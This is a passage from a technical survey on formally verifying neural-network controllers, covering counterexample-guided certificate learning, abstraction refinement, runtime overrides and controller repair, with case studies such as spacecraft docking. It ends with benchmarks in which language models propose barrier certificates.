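Experiments by Peruffo and colleagues in 2020 showed the benefit of sending counterexamples back to the learner. They compared their CEGIS loop with an older method that trained on a dense sample of the whole state space and checked the result only at the end. For an aircraft avoiding an obstacle, the older method used about 2.1 million samples and 53 minutes of training. The CEGIS loop used 500 samples and 20 seconds of training, and the solver accepted the loop's first candidate in a hundredth of a second.

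They also gave Z3 the candidates that a sum-of-squares program had found for five of the eight test systems. Z3 confirmed one, refuted one and ran out of time on three. The candidates' coefficients differed widely in size and had many decimal places, which slows solvers down.

None of these systems had a neural controller. The largest had eight state variables but linear dynamics, and its certificate was a two-neuron network with linear activations, so the boundary of the invariant was flat.

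The same research group at Oxford released the loop as a tool, Fossil, in 2021. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) describes its successor, Fossil 2.0. Two components connect the learner and the solver. A "translator" turns the network into a formula and rounds its coefficients before the check, so the proof applies to the rounded function. A "consolidator" takes the solver's single counterexample, scatters random points around it and moves them in the direction that makes the violation worse, so the learner gets a group of useful samples from one slow query.

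Edwards and colleagues ran Fossil 2.0 ten times on each of 26 benchmarks, most of them with two or three state variables. Nearly all the runs succeeded within the limit of 25 or 100 rounds. On the hardest benchmark, whose initial set was in two separate pieces, half the runs succeeded. On one barrier problem, the first version of Fossil succeeded in 50% of runs and took 102 seconds on average, while Fossil 2.0 succeeded in every run and took 14 seconds.

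Fossil 2.0 can also learn a controller together with the certificate. For this, Edwards and colleagues added a loss term that rewards motion towards the origin, which raised the success rate on six control benchmarks from 80% to 97%. Almost all the learned controllers were linear functions, so the results provide little evidence about controllers with hidden layers.

By 2025 Abate was using "neural proofs" for a wider programme that extends the same loop to systems with random behaviour, where the certificate may bound the probability of failure. He says the programme still needs better scalability, well-maintained software and proof rules that work for every system that has the property being proved. One branch replaces the solver with a statistical guarantee derived from the training samples. This scales better, but the certificate then holds only with a stated confidence.

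*Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) applies the loop to networks of systems that influence each other after a delay, and uses symmetry to reduce the verification work. In a star-shaped network with identical outer nodes, for example, the verifier has to check only the hub and one outer node.

### A learned certificate for the docking spacecraft

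Fossil's benchmarks are small and use simple controllers. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, applied the loop to the docking spacecraft, whose controller is a trained ReLU network. They first simulated networks of different sizes on 4,000 random runs each. A network with two layers of 32 neurons docked in every run but stayed safe in only 5% of them, while one with two layers of 64 docked and stayed safe in every run. Docking took about 50 steps or more, too many to check with a query that contains one copy of the network per step.

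For the proof they chose a controller with two layers of 20 neurons and a certificate V with two layers of 30, roughly the smallest networks for which the loop finished in a reasonable time. One function proves both safety and liveness:

- V(x) ≤ 1 for every initial state;
- V(x) ≥ 1.00001 for every unsafe state;
- if V(x) ≤ 1 and the craft has not docked, then V(x′) ≤ V(x) − 10⁻⁷.

V starts at or below 1 and only falls, so the craft cannot reach an unsafe state before it docks. V also has a lower limit, so it cannot keep falling by 10⁻⁷ per step, and the craft must eventually dock. This gives only a weak bound on how long docking takes. If V never went below −10, for example, the conditions would still permit 110 million steps. The proof also doesn't cover what happens after docking. As Edwards and colleagues point out for certificates of this kind, the system may then leave the goal and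 even become unsafe.

Mandal and colleagues simplified training by fixing V at −10 in the docking square and at 1.2 in the unsafe region, and using the network only for the values in between. They call this filtering. The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically, which leaves only the other two for training. They gave the third condition ten times the weight of the start condition because it is much harder to satisfy.

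In each round, the program trains the controller and the certificate together until the loss is exactly zero, and then Marabou searches for a violation. The query for the third condition contains the controller once and the certificate twice, for x and x′, for a total of 160 hidden neurons. If Marabou finds a violation, the program samples several points near it so that the networks learn to behave well in the whole neighbourhood. It then trains them again with smaller adjustments.

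Mandal and colleagues tried five starting squares, extending from 1 m to 5 m in each direction from the chief, and ran five trials of up to 12 hours on each. Without filtering, only one of the 25 trials produced a proof. With filtering, all five trials succeeded for 2 m, two succeeded for 3 m, and none succeeded for 4 m or 5 m.

They reached larger regions by proving them in stages. A second controller, with its own certificate, only has to bring the craft from a larger square into the region where the earlier certificate is at most 1. The earlier controller then takes over. At each stage, they continued from the fastest of five trials:

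| Starting square | Stages | Time using the fastest trials | Successful trials in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 m | 1 | 1.2 hours | 5 of 5 |
| ±3 m | 1 | 1.0 hour | 2 of 5 |
| ±4 m | 1 | none within 12 hours | 0 of 5 |
| ±4 m | 2 | 1.6 hours | 5 of 5 |
| ±7 m | 3 | 2.5 hours | 5 of 5 |
| ±11 m | 5 | 5.7 hours | 5 of 5 |

The total is 5.7 hours if all five trials of a stage run in parallel and the engineer stops at the first success. If the last stage is timed by its slowest trial instead, the total is 9.1 hours. The proof for ±11 m covers five controllers and a rule for switching between them, not a single network, and the original benchmark allows starts up to 150 m away. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) counts this work among the methods that give stronger assurance but become harder to scale as the certificate, the controller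 or the number of state variables grows.

### Neural invariants for digital circuits

Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues presented *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* at NeurIPS in December 2025. It verifies digital circuits written in the hardware language SystemVerilog. Each circuit's state is a finite number of bits, and only the certificate is a neural network. The method is still relevant to neural controllers because its learner works differently and because one network proves combinations of safety and liveness properties. An earlier version, *Neural Model Checking* (2024), handled only liveness.

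The method runs the circuit alongside a small automaton that watches for violations. The automaton has some marked states, and it can visit them infinitely often only if the run violates the specification. The proof therefore has to show that every run visits marked states finitely many times. The network assigns a whole number V to each combined state s of circuit and automaton, and there is a threshold κ such that

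- V(s) ≤ κ for every initial state;
- if V(s) ≤ κ, then V(s′) ≤ V(s), and V(s′) ≤ V(s) − 1 if s is marked.

The states with V(s) ≤ κ form an inductive invariant, because no transition from one of these states increases V. Within this set, V falls by at least one at every visit to a marked state. The circuit has finitely many states, so V has a smallest value and can fall only finitely often.

Their example is a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by one at each tick. Signal a is on while the counter is below 60, and signal b comes on at 60. The specification requires b to come on eventually and a to stay on until then. The automaton stays in a marked state until it reads b, and in that state V is 61 minus the counter. V therefore falls from 61 to 1, and it stays at 0 after b comes on. The automaton has another marked state that it enters if a goes off too early, and the invariant excludes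 that state.

Giacobbe and colleagues use an optimisation program instead of gradient descent to search for whole-number weights that satisfy every condition on the sample. The sample starts empty and is filled only with counterexamples. The learner begins with a linear function. If no weights fit, it adds a hidden neuron and tries again, up to five times. Linear functions alone solved 48% of the tasks, and adding neurons raised the share to 87%.

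They compared the method with three established hardware verifiers on 634 tasks, with a limit of five hours per task:

| Property | Tasks | Neural certificate | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 |
| Liveness only | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
| Safety and liveness | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 |

On the combined properties, the neural method was faster than all three competitors for 61% of the tasks, and at least 100 times faster for 43%. For safety alone, where the certificate is just an invariant, the older tools solved more tasks. The tasks come from eleven textbook-style designs, and Giacobbe and colleagues caution that other workloads may give different results.

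### When the loop does not finish

The loop may never return a certificate. Edwards and colleagues stress that a failed search does not show that the system lacks the property. The engineer has to find out which part is failing.

If the loss never reaches zero, gradient descent may be stuck even though a candidate with zero loss exists. This can happen even in the toy system. Suppose the sample contains the initial state 0.5, an unsafe state 3.1 and the steps from 2.5 to 2.75 and from 2.75 to 3.125. For simplicity, the loss here is the sum of its terms, without averaging or a margin. If training starts at c = 2.5, gradient descent can reduce the loss by raising c to include 2.75. At c = 2.75 the step to 3.125 also adds to the loss, so gradient descent raises c further to include 3.125. Once c passes 3.1, the penalty for the unsafe state grows as fast as the penalty for that step shrinks,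 so the loss stays at 0.025 and training stops. Yet every c from 0.5 up to just below 2.5 has zero loss on this sample.

The easiest test is to restart from other initial weights. The toy learner succeeds immediately from c = 1. On the 3 m docking problem, two of five identical trials finished.

If every restart fails, the sample may contain a chain of steps from an initial state to an unsafe one. This could happen in the toy system if it were allowed to start at 2.2. If such a chain exists, the controller is unsafe and no template can work. The engineer can look for these chains by simulating runs from the sampled initial states.

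If there is no chain, some set satisfies all the conditions on the sample, but the template may be too weak to express it. If gradient descent finds no fit, that does not show the template is too weak, because it may have missed a solution. An exact learner like the one for circuits can show that no weights within its limits fit the sample. The engineer should then widen the network or add a term to the template.

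The loss may also reach zero in every round while the solver keeps finding new violations. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) explains that the loop can run forever because there are infinitely many candidates to reject. It proves that the loop always ends if the candidates are weighted sums of fixed functions, such as θ₁x² + θ₂x⁴, and only the weights are unknown. Each counterexample gives a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy. Because the learner proposes weights near the centre of the remaining region, each inequality removes a substantial part of it. The loop ends when it finds a certificate or when the region is too small to contain a ball of a chosen radius. In the second case, any certificate the search missed would work only within a very narrow range of weights.

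The same idea applies to barrier certificates under the stricter rule B(x′) ≤ B(x) for all states, because that inequality is also linear in the unknowns. It does not apply to networks with trainable hidden layers, and Hsieh and colleagues list Fossil among the tools that are not guaranteed to finish. For such tools, it helps to record the size of the violation in each round. If it shrinks towards zero, the candidates are probably approaching a borderline case like c = 2, and a larger margin in the loss can move them away from it. If the violations appear in new places each time, the sample is probably too sparse.

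Sometimes the verifier rejects a valid candidate. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) analyses this for certificates which prove that neighbouring runs converge towards each other. One of the paper's verifiers tests a condition at grid points and requires a margin at each point large enough to guarantee that the condition also holds between them. If the tested function changes by at most L per unit of distance and every state is within τ of a grid point, the margin has to be L·τ.

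For the toy candidate |x| ≤ 1.5, the next state stays at least 0.25 inside the border, and L is 1.5. With five evenly spaced points, τ is 0.375 and the required margin Lτ is 0.5625, so the verifier rejects the candidate and returns the state 1.5 as a counterexample, even though 1.5 moves to 1.25, which is inside the set. Ten points are enough to prove the candidate. The candidate |x| ≤ 1.9 has a margin of only 0.05 and needs 58 points, and for |x| ≤ 2 no number of points is enough. In n dimensions, a grid with k points per axis has kⁿ points.

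Engineers can detect these false alarms by substituting the returned state into the exact conditions. The solver dReal, which both Fossil versions can use, also returns false counterexamples, because it permits a small error δ. Peruffo and colleagues found these counterexamples useful as extra training data, since they push the next candidate away from the borderline. Edwards and colleagues warn that false counterexamples can keep the loop running even after it finds a valid certificate.

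Demanding a fixed margin in training does not always help. If the learner can multiply the whole certificate by 10, both the margin and L grow tenfold, and so does the verifier's requirement. Preciado therefore tried dividing the tested value by the overall size of the certificate, but this did not produce more proofs in his matched experiments.

If the loop runs out of time, the engineer can time the learner and the solver separately to find which is slow. On one Fossil benchmark, learning took 0.03 of 39 seconds on average, so the solver was the bottleneck. On another, learning took 1.75 of 1.81 seconds. If the solver is slow, a smaller certificate, a simpler activation function or a different verifier can help. Peruffo and colleagues saved solver time by checking the start and safety conditions first, and checking the harder condition on the border only if both held.

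### What people still choose

The loop automates the search for numbers, but people still choose the initial, unsafe and goal sets, which determine what the proof means. They also choose the region in which the program takes samples and the solver checks the conditions. A barrier certificate checked only on a limited region does not cover a run that leaves that region. Mandal and colleagues therefore counted every position more than a metre outside the starting square as unsafe, so the proof also shows that the spacecraft stays in the region the solver checked.

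Some tolerances also affect what the certificate proves, such as the size of the small region around the goal that Lyapunov proofs often leave out. Hsieh and colleagues verify systems with unknown equations, using only samples and a limit on how quickly the system's behaviour can change from one state to another. The user must supply this limit, and if it is too low, the proof may be wrong.

Other choices affect only whether the loop succeeds and how long it takes. Mandal and colleagues list two margins, two loss weights, two learning rates and two fixed values for the filter, which they found by experiment. Giacobbe and colleagues need a limit on the size of the weights. They picked it from eight options, several based on the largest number a register in the circuit can hold.

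For the docking problem, people also chose the intermediate squares, and Mandal and colleagues leave a general method for choosing them to future work. Adding stages did not always shorten the proof, which for ±6 m took an average of 4.6 hours with three stages, 3.9 with four and 6.0 with five.

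## Changing the abstraction or the controller when the proof fails

Sometimes no candidate passes, even after the engineer has tried other templates, restarted the training and given the solver more time. The engineer can then either give the solver a simpler system to check or change the controller until a proof succeeds.

### Why proofs carry over and counterexamples may not

An abstraction is a simpler system that can do everything the real one can, and possibly more. A common way to build one is to group the real states into blocks and treat each block as a single state. A block is initial if it contains an initial state, and one block can step to another if any state in the first can step to any state in the second. Every real run then corresponds to a run through the blocks. If no run through the blocks reaches a block containing a bad state, the real system is safe, and the union of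 the reachable blocks is an inductive invariant.

Counterexamples do not always carry over from the abstraction to the real system, because the abstraction may allow runs that the real system does not have. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues illustrate this in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property to prove is that the light always turns red again. If an abstraction merges green and yellow into one state, "go", then the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself, and the abstraction has a run that stays in "go" forever. The real light has no such run, so the counterexample is spurious.

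Their method dates from 2000 and is known as CEGAR, after the paper's title. It uses spurious counterexamples to improve the abstraction:

1. Build an initial abstraction. Clarke and colleagues put two states in the same block if they satisfy the same conditions in the program and the property.
2. Check the property on the abstraction. If it holds, stop, because it also holds for the real system.
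3. Otherwise, try to follow the abstract counterexample in the real system. If a real run can follow it, report the violation and stop.
4. If no real run can, find the place where the real runs and the counterexample part, split the block there so that this counterexample disappears, and return to step 2.

For the toy system, the loop could start with two blocks, the safe states |x| ≤ 3 and the unsafe states. The safe block can step to the unsafe block, because 3 moves to 3.5. This counterexample is spurious, because every run starts within 0.5 of zero and is within 0.25 after one step. The loop therefore has to separate the initial states from the safe states that step into the unsafe block, those with |x| above 2.667. If it cuts the safe block at 1.5, the proof is complete, because the inner block steps only to itself. If it instead removes only the states that step into the unsafe block,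 it runs forever, as did the earlier attempt to trim |x| ≤ 2.5 this way.

Clarke and colleagues guarantee that their loop ends with either a proof or a real counterexample, but only for systems with finitely many states. They prove that finding the coarsest split that removes a counterexample is NP-hard, so their program uses a faster rule that may create more blocks than necessary. Two existing checkers had failed on a Fujitsu chip design with about 350 variables. The new program simplified 144 of the variables, refined the abstraction three times and found a subtle error.

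Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues extended CEGAR to systems with continuous variables in *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*. A neural controller adds another source of spurious counterexamples, because a path through the blocks may rely on an action that the network chooses somewhere in a block but not in the states that the run actually visits. Vinzent and colleagues adapted CEGAR to handle this in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. Previously, a person had to supply the conditions that define the blocks, but their tool finds them through refinement. In their experiments, no other approach proved any controller safe.

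### Dropping inputs that do not matter

An engineer who knows what the inputs mean can often choose an abstraction directly. In whiRL 2.0, the user marks input fields that seem irrelevant to the property, and the tool drops them from the query, so they may take any value. Each abstract state stands for all the real states that agree on the remaining fields. If Marabou returns unsat, the property holds for the original system. If it returns a spurious counterexample, whiRL 2.0 goes back to the original query instead of refining the abstraction. Amir and colleagues note that the systems they study have few kinds of input, so a user has few combinations to try.

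Amir and colleagues used this on DeepRM, the controller that assigns jobs to a computing cluster. They let the twenty inputs that describe memory and processor use vary freely. Within seconds, whiRL 2.0 proved the result about identical jobs, that the network always ranks starting the second job in the queue above waiting.

This proof settles three older properties. The first holds: DeepRM does not wait when the cluster is free and the queue contains small jobs. The other two require DeepRM to wait when the cluster is full, one for small jobs and one for large jobs. Both fail in every such state, whereas the first version of whiRL had found only individual counterexamples. Because the proof holds without the dropped inputs, it also shows that the preference does not depend on how busy the cluster is, which explains these results.

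Dropping the wrong fields makes the answer useless. In Aurora, the sending ratios distinguish heavy loss from excellent conditions. Without them, a query checking that Aurora lowers its rate under heavy loss would also cover states with no loss, where Aurora should raise its rate. Marabou would probably return one of those states as a counterexample.

### A program that overrides the network

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) goes further and verifies a short program in place of the network. The program imitates the network, but the network can act in ways the program does not allow. The program is therefore not an abstraction in the sense above, and a proof about it does not apply to the network. To address this, Zhu and colleagues let the program override the network while the system is running.

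The method works as follows, with an upright pendulum as the example:

1. The user chooses the form of the program. For the pendulum, the action is θ₁η + θ₂ω, where η is the angle, ω is the angular velocity, and θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown.
2. A random search adjusts the unknowns so that the program's actions in simulated runs come close to the network's, with a large penalty for unsafe states. In one case it found −12.05η − 5.87ω.
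3. A sum-of-squares solver looks for a polynomial barrier certificate, normally of degree 4, for the system under this program.
4. If it finds none, the method halves the region of initial states around a sample point and tries again. If it finds one, the method picks an initial state that no invariant covers yet and repeats the search from there.

When the invariants cover all the initial states, the result is a program with several branches. Each branch checks whether the state lies in one of the invariants and, if so, applies the matching linear rule. Each rule keeps the system inside its own invariant, so the union of the invariants is inductive too.

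At every step, the override uses the environment model to predict where the network's action would lead. If the predicted state is inside the union, the network acts. Otherwise the program acts, and the proof guarantees that its action keeps the system inside. A control envelope serves a similar purpose, but a verifier checks in advance that the network always stays within it.

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 systems with 2 to 18 state variables, in 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. A selection shows the range of results:

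| System | State variables | Failures without the override | Overrides in 5 million decisions | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.7% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

In seven of the 15 systems, the network never failed and the program never had to act. In the other eight, the override prevented every failure. The override slowed the controller by 2% to 10% in every system except the oscillator. Finding the program and its invariants took 41 seconds to 20 minutes.

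The program often acts more than once to prevent a single failure. In the platoon, the network tends to output another unsafe action right after a correction, so it takes several corrections to bring the cars into a region that the network can handle. For the oscillator, 26% of the overrides were unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for unsafe states, which made the program more cautious than the network.

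The network is still worth keeping because the program performs worse alone. The cart took an average of 1,913 steps to settle under the program alone and 681 under the network with the override. A higher-degree invariant is more flexible, so it leaves the network more freedom, but it takes longer to evaluate. For a self-driving car, moving from degree 4 to degree 8 reduced the number of overrides by 4% and raised the extra running time from 7% to 27%.

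When the environment changes, the engineer can replace the program without retraining the network. For a pendulum that was 0.3 kg heavier, Zhu and colleagues found a new program in under ten minutes, while training a network of the size they used took at least 25 minutes.

The guarantee applies to an approximate model of the environment. Zhu and colleagues divide time into steps of 0.01 seconds and assume that the state's rate of change stays constant during each step (Euler's method). A car that accelerates at 2 m/s² travels 0.1 mm further in each step than this method predicts, which adds up to 10 cm in ten seconds. The proof also does not cover the states between steps.

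Later researchers kept the override but changed when it acts. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues review this work in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026). Corsi and colleagues used verification in advance to find the regions where an override might be needed, so it can stay inactive elsewhere. Maderbacher and colleagues (2025) let the network act only in a region from which recovery is certain, and a simpler controller takes over outside it.

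### Redesigning the docking controller

Mandal and colleagues tried an abstraction for the docking spacecraft without success. They divided the positions within 10 m of the chief and a range of velocities into cells, and used Marabou to find which cells could lead to which. If no path through the cells formed a cycle or left the grid, every run would have to end at the chief. But they kept finding cycles, which grew longer as they made the cells smaller.

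Such cycles can be spurious. In the toy system, the cell from 0.2 to 0.5 has a transition to itself because 0.5 moves to 0.25, but every run leaves this cell within two steps.

A finer abstraction could not have made the proof succeed for the original controller, which had two layers of 256 neurons. For many regions, Marabou found counterexamples to steady progress no matter how many steps ahead it checked. In one counterexample, the craft started almost at rest, about half a metre from the chief in each direction, then moved steadily away and turned back only after many steps. Mandal and colleagues therefore first decided what they wanted to prove, then trained a new controller to suit the proof.

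They needed a quantity that keeps falling. The Manhattan distance |x| + |y| does not always do so, because a craft that is moving away needs time to brake. Their condition therefore allows either the distance or the speed to fall. With x′, y′, ẋ′ and ẏ′ for the values after k steps, and ε for a small positive number, it is

(|x′| + |y′|) − (|x| + |y|) < −ε  or  (|ẋ′| + |ẏ′|) − (|ẋ| + |ẏ|) < −ε

If this holds in every state, the craft must eventually get closer. Otherwise its speed would fall by more than ε again and again until it dropped below zero, which is impossible.

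Mandal and colleagues then made four changes to the training:

- **Reward.** The original reward for approaching the chief used the straight-line distance. The new one uses the Manhattan distance d, and a step from d to d′ earns 2(2^(−d′/5) − 2^(−d/5)) + 2(2^(−2d′) − 2^(−2d)). Moving from 5 m to 4.5 m earns about 0.07, and the last half metre earns 1.13.
- **Inputs.** The original network also received its current speed and the speed limit. Both follow from the position and velocity, so removing them took away no information. Mandal and colleagues expected this to make irregular paths less likely.
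- **Network.** They cut each layer from 256 neurons to 20 and replaced the smooth tanh function with ReLU. A query about 12 steps now involves 480 hidden neurons instead of 6,144.
- **Distances.** Training runs start within 5 m of the chief instead of 150 m, and the craft has to come within 0.25 m instead of 0.5 m to count as docked.

From the starting point of the counterexample above, the new controller flies almost straight to the chief.

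Marabou checked the condition for positions up to 25 m from the chief in each direction and velocities up to 0.2 m/s in each direction. Mandal and colleagues began with 25 regions and split any that timed out, ending with 71. The condition held in all 71, with k between 1 and 12 and a median of 3. Half the regions took less than two seconds each, the slowest took 72 minutes, and the total was about 3.8 hours. Regions close to the chief were the hardest to check.

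This proves less than docking. The craft has to come closer at some point, but it may move away again afterwards. For example, it could satisfy the condition forever by following a long oval path around the chief, moving fast when it is near and slowly when it is far. To rule this out, Mandal and colleagues would also have to prove that a craft moving towards the chief gets closer by at least ε within some number of steps, which they leave to future work. The argument also requires the condition to hold in every state a run visits, but the check does not establish that runs stay within the 71 regions. The check does not cover the speed limit either. Mandal and colleagues' learned certificate for the same problem proves both docking and the speed limit, but only for starts no more than 11 m away in each direction.

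### Splitting the task between several networks

Dividing the task can also shorten the proof. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) does this for a simulated model racing car that has to get round a track without hitting the walls. The controller receives 1,081 laser measurements of the distance to the walls, but not the car's position. Earlier proofs for this car covered only short stretches of a single known track.

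Ivanov and colleagues built tracks from five kinds of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. They trained a small network for each kind, and another that predicts from the laser measurements which kind of segment the car is in. Each kind also has an entry region and an exit region, which a program proposes as boxes based on simulated runs. The proof then has two parts:

- from any state in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region within a limited number of steps and without a crash;
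- from any exit region, the car passes directly into the entry region of whichever segment comes next.

Together, the regions work like an inductive invariant in which one step is a whole segment. The verifier follows the car through only one segment at a time, but the proof covers every sequence of the five kinds of segment. The proof also covers wrong predictions, because the verifier analyses the networks together and does not assume that the predictor is right. Dividing the task also made training easier, as Ivanov and colleagues found it much harder to train a single network for an entire track.

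### Repairing a controller where the proof fails

Retraining can remove one fault and introduce another elsewhere. Kresse and colleagues therefore developed ReachECO, which changes a trained controller only where a proof requires it.

Blocking the last action before a failure is often not enough. Suppose the toy controller had a fault that made it output 0 instead of −1 for states from 1.5 to 1.6, and that a run could start at 1.5. The state would then go to 2.25, 2.375, 2.56, 2.84 and 3.27, becoming unsafe at the fifth step even though the controller outputs −1, the strongest correction allowed, from the second step onwards. No permitted action can keep the system safe once the state is above 2. The repair has to change the output at 1.5, where −1 would lead to 1.25.

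ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite grid of cells and output one fixed action in each cell. Kresse and colleagues use a type that engineers can train by gradient descent and then convert exactly into a digital circuit. Because the action is constant within a cell, the verifier does not have to estimate the network's output. The procedure is:

1. Starting from the initial states, compute boxes that contain all the states the system can reach after one step, two steps and so on.
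2. If a box can lead to an unsafe state, or to one from which failure is already certain, look for a different action that keeps it safe.
3. If no action does, go back one step and look for an action there that keeps the system safe for one step longer.
4. When there is a remedy for every failure, use a constraint solver to choose one action for each cell, as close as possible to the original. If two remedies need different actions in the same cell, go back further.
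5. Recompute the boxes from the earliest step that the changes affect. If the new boxes lie inside the previous ones, the controller is safe for all time.

The procedure may also return "unknown" or stop at a preset number of steps, in which case the proof covers only those steps. The repair is a small extra circuit that adds a correction in the changed cells and zero everywhere else. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and never returns an unsafe controller. If the search tries every action, the procedure finds a repair whenever one exists that the box approximation can confirm. They call such an exhaustive search "largely aspirational" and try only a few actions in their experiments.

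One test uses adaptive cruise control, for which Teuber and colleagues had an exact braking condition. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for all time. Without the braking condition, and with full braking as the only alternative action, this took 19 seconds on average and changed 13% of the controller's behaviour. With the condition, it took 2 seconds and changed 8%. A loop that retrained the same kind of controller on counterexamples also led to a proof, but needed the braking condition, took 25 seconds and changed 97%. Without the condition, retraining produced no controller that was safe in every simulated run.

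ReachECO also handled the docking problem. No entry in a 2025 verification competition had proved the speed limit for that benchmark's whole initial region, even for 40 steps. Kresse and colleagues started from a larger region and proved both docking and the speed limit for three controllers, which meant following the boxes for more than 850 steps. One controller needed no changes, and another needed changes in five cells. The third, which had been safe in only 76% of simulated runs from this region, needed changes in 3,309 cells, fewer than one in 100,000. The three proofs took between 15 and 65 minutes, and none of the controllers received less reward afterwards.

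In a third test, a car had to steer between two obstacles. It never failed in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier reported a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, some in places the simulated runs rarely visited. Kresse and colleagues do not know whether these changes prevent rare collisions or only compensate for boxes that are too large. ReachECO treats a spurious counterexample like a real one and changes the controller until the counterexample disappears, even where a finer abstraction might have been enough.

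The method does not yet apply to ordinary ReLU networks. Kresse and colleagues tried an existing patching technique on the cruise controller from Teuber and colleagues. The patch changed only 1.2% of the controller's behaviour, but the verifier did not support the patched network, so they could not obtain a proof. Searching for a remedy also takes a lot of computation when the mistake occurs many steps before the failure. All the test systems have few state variables.

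### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ in what they cost, how much they change the controller and what the engineer can claim afterwards:

| Remedy | Time | Effect on the controller | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping inputs (DeepRM) | seconds | none | the original network |
| Program with override (15 systems) | up to 20 minutes, then 2–21% more running time | program makes up to 1.9% of decisions | safety in a model with fixed time steps |
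| Redesign with k-induction (docking) | new training and 3.8 hours of checking | smaller network, trained from nearby starts | distance falls at some point |
| Repair (cruise control and docking) | 2 seconds to 65 minutes | from no change to 13% | safety for all time, or until docking |

Dropping inputs is the remedy that takes the least effort to try, and it leaves the controller unchanged. It can only help if the controller already has the property, so it isn't worth trying once an engineer has found a real failure.

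An override suits a network that fails occasionally but performs well otherwise. The proof covers only the program and its invariants, so the engineer can retrain or replace the network without a new proof. But the override has to run for as long as the system does, and it needs accurate measurements of the state. It also guarantees only safety, so a network that the program keeps correcting may never finish its task.

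A repaired or redesigned controller needs no such supervision, but any later training invalidates its proof. Redesign is the most demanding option, because somebody has to understand why the proof failed and rebuild the training around that. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) describes a tool that verifies the controller during training and uses the results to adjust the reward, but training still took longer overall than with the standard algorithms. A customer who needs the docking controller to work from the original 150 m would also have to start again.

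## Letting a language model propose the invariant

In most of the methods so far, a person chooses the form of the invariant, such as a polynomial of degree 4 or a network with two layers of 30 neurons, and a program finds the numbers. A language model can write the whole formula at once from a description of the system.

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) explain in *BarrierBench* that a language model might be able to propose invariants because it may have picked up from text some of what experts know about choosing templates. Experts tend to choose a template by analogy with systems they have solved before, and they pass this know-how on in words instead of as a procedure.

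### The loop behind BarrierBench

BarrierBench is a collection of 100 systems with one to eight state variables, each with an initial set and an unsafe set. In 68 of them the control inputs are still open, so the model has to design a controller together with the barrier certificate. The loop is a form of CEGIS with a language model as the learner:

1. The program searches a database of solved systems for ones with the same basic features, such as the number of variables. The language model picks the most similar one and receives its certificate as an example, with a warning not to copy it.
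2. The model writes a certificate and, if necessary, a controller. It has to fill in every coefficient.
3. The program tests the barrier conditions on 5,000 sampled states and discards the candidate if any of them fails.
4. An SMT solver searches for a violation anywhere in the state space, and the program returns what it finds to the model.
5. The model may refine the candidate four times. The first two refinements change only coefficients, and later ones may add or remove terms. If none succeeds, the model starts again with a different form, up to five times in all.

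In one of the simplest systems, each step takes the state (x₁, x₂) to (−0.01x₂, 0.01x₁). The model proposed B(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5. The initial state furthest from the origin is (0.4, 0.55), where B is −0.0375, and the unsafe state nearest the origin is (0.45, 0.6), where B is 0.0625. Every step divides the distance from the origin by 100, so B never rises.

With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 systems, and with the full loop it solved 90. ChatGPT-4o went from 17 to 46. Of Claude's 90 successes, 49 came from its first proposal, only eight more than with the single prompt. The other 41 needed at least one more attempt, so retrying contributed far more than the examples from the database. The ten unsolved systems have complicated nonlinear equations, and several combine trigonometric and exponential terms. For some of them the model found no valid certificate, and for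 others the solvers could not determine whether the conditions held.

The success rate of 90% partly reflects easy problems. Many of the systems have a separate, unlimited control input for each state variable, so a controller can cancel almost any unwanted motion. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) kept only 32 of the 100 systems for their own benchmark. They dropped 54 for reasons such as the controller cancelling the nonlinear terms or the extra variables hardly affecting the others. They kept none of the nine systems with five or more variables.

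### LLM2Cert from specification to proof

Cao and colleagues collected 105 systems: 80 from earlier publications, 11 harder versions of published ones and 14 new ones with five to ten variables. About half the tasks ask for a proof of safety, and the others concern stability or invariant sets. Their program, LLM2Cert, starts from a typed specification, a form with fixed fields for the equations, the region of interest, the initial and unsafe sets, the limits on control and the property to prove. The system in their running example is

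ẋ₁ = x₂ + u₀

ẋ₂ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

Runs start within 0.6 of the origin, the unsafe states lie within 1 of the point (2, 2), and both control inputs must stay between −1 and 1.

The language model, gpt-5.6-sol, proposed a certificate and a controller:

W(x) = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²)

LLM2Cert reverses the usual sign, so the invariant is the set where W ≥ 0, a disc of radius 1. The program could not read the model's first answer because the answer began with "B =". The model corrected this after it received the error message.

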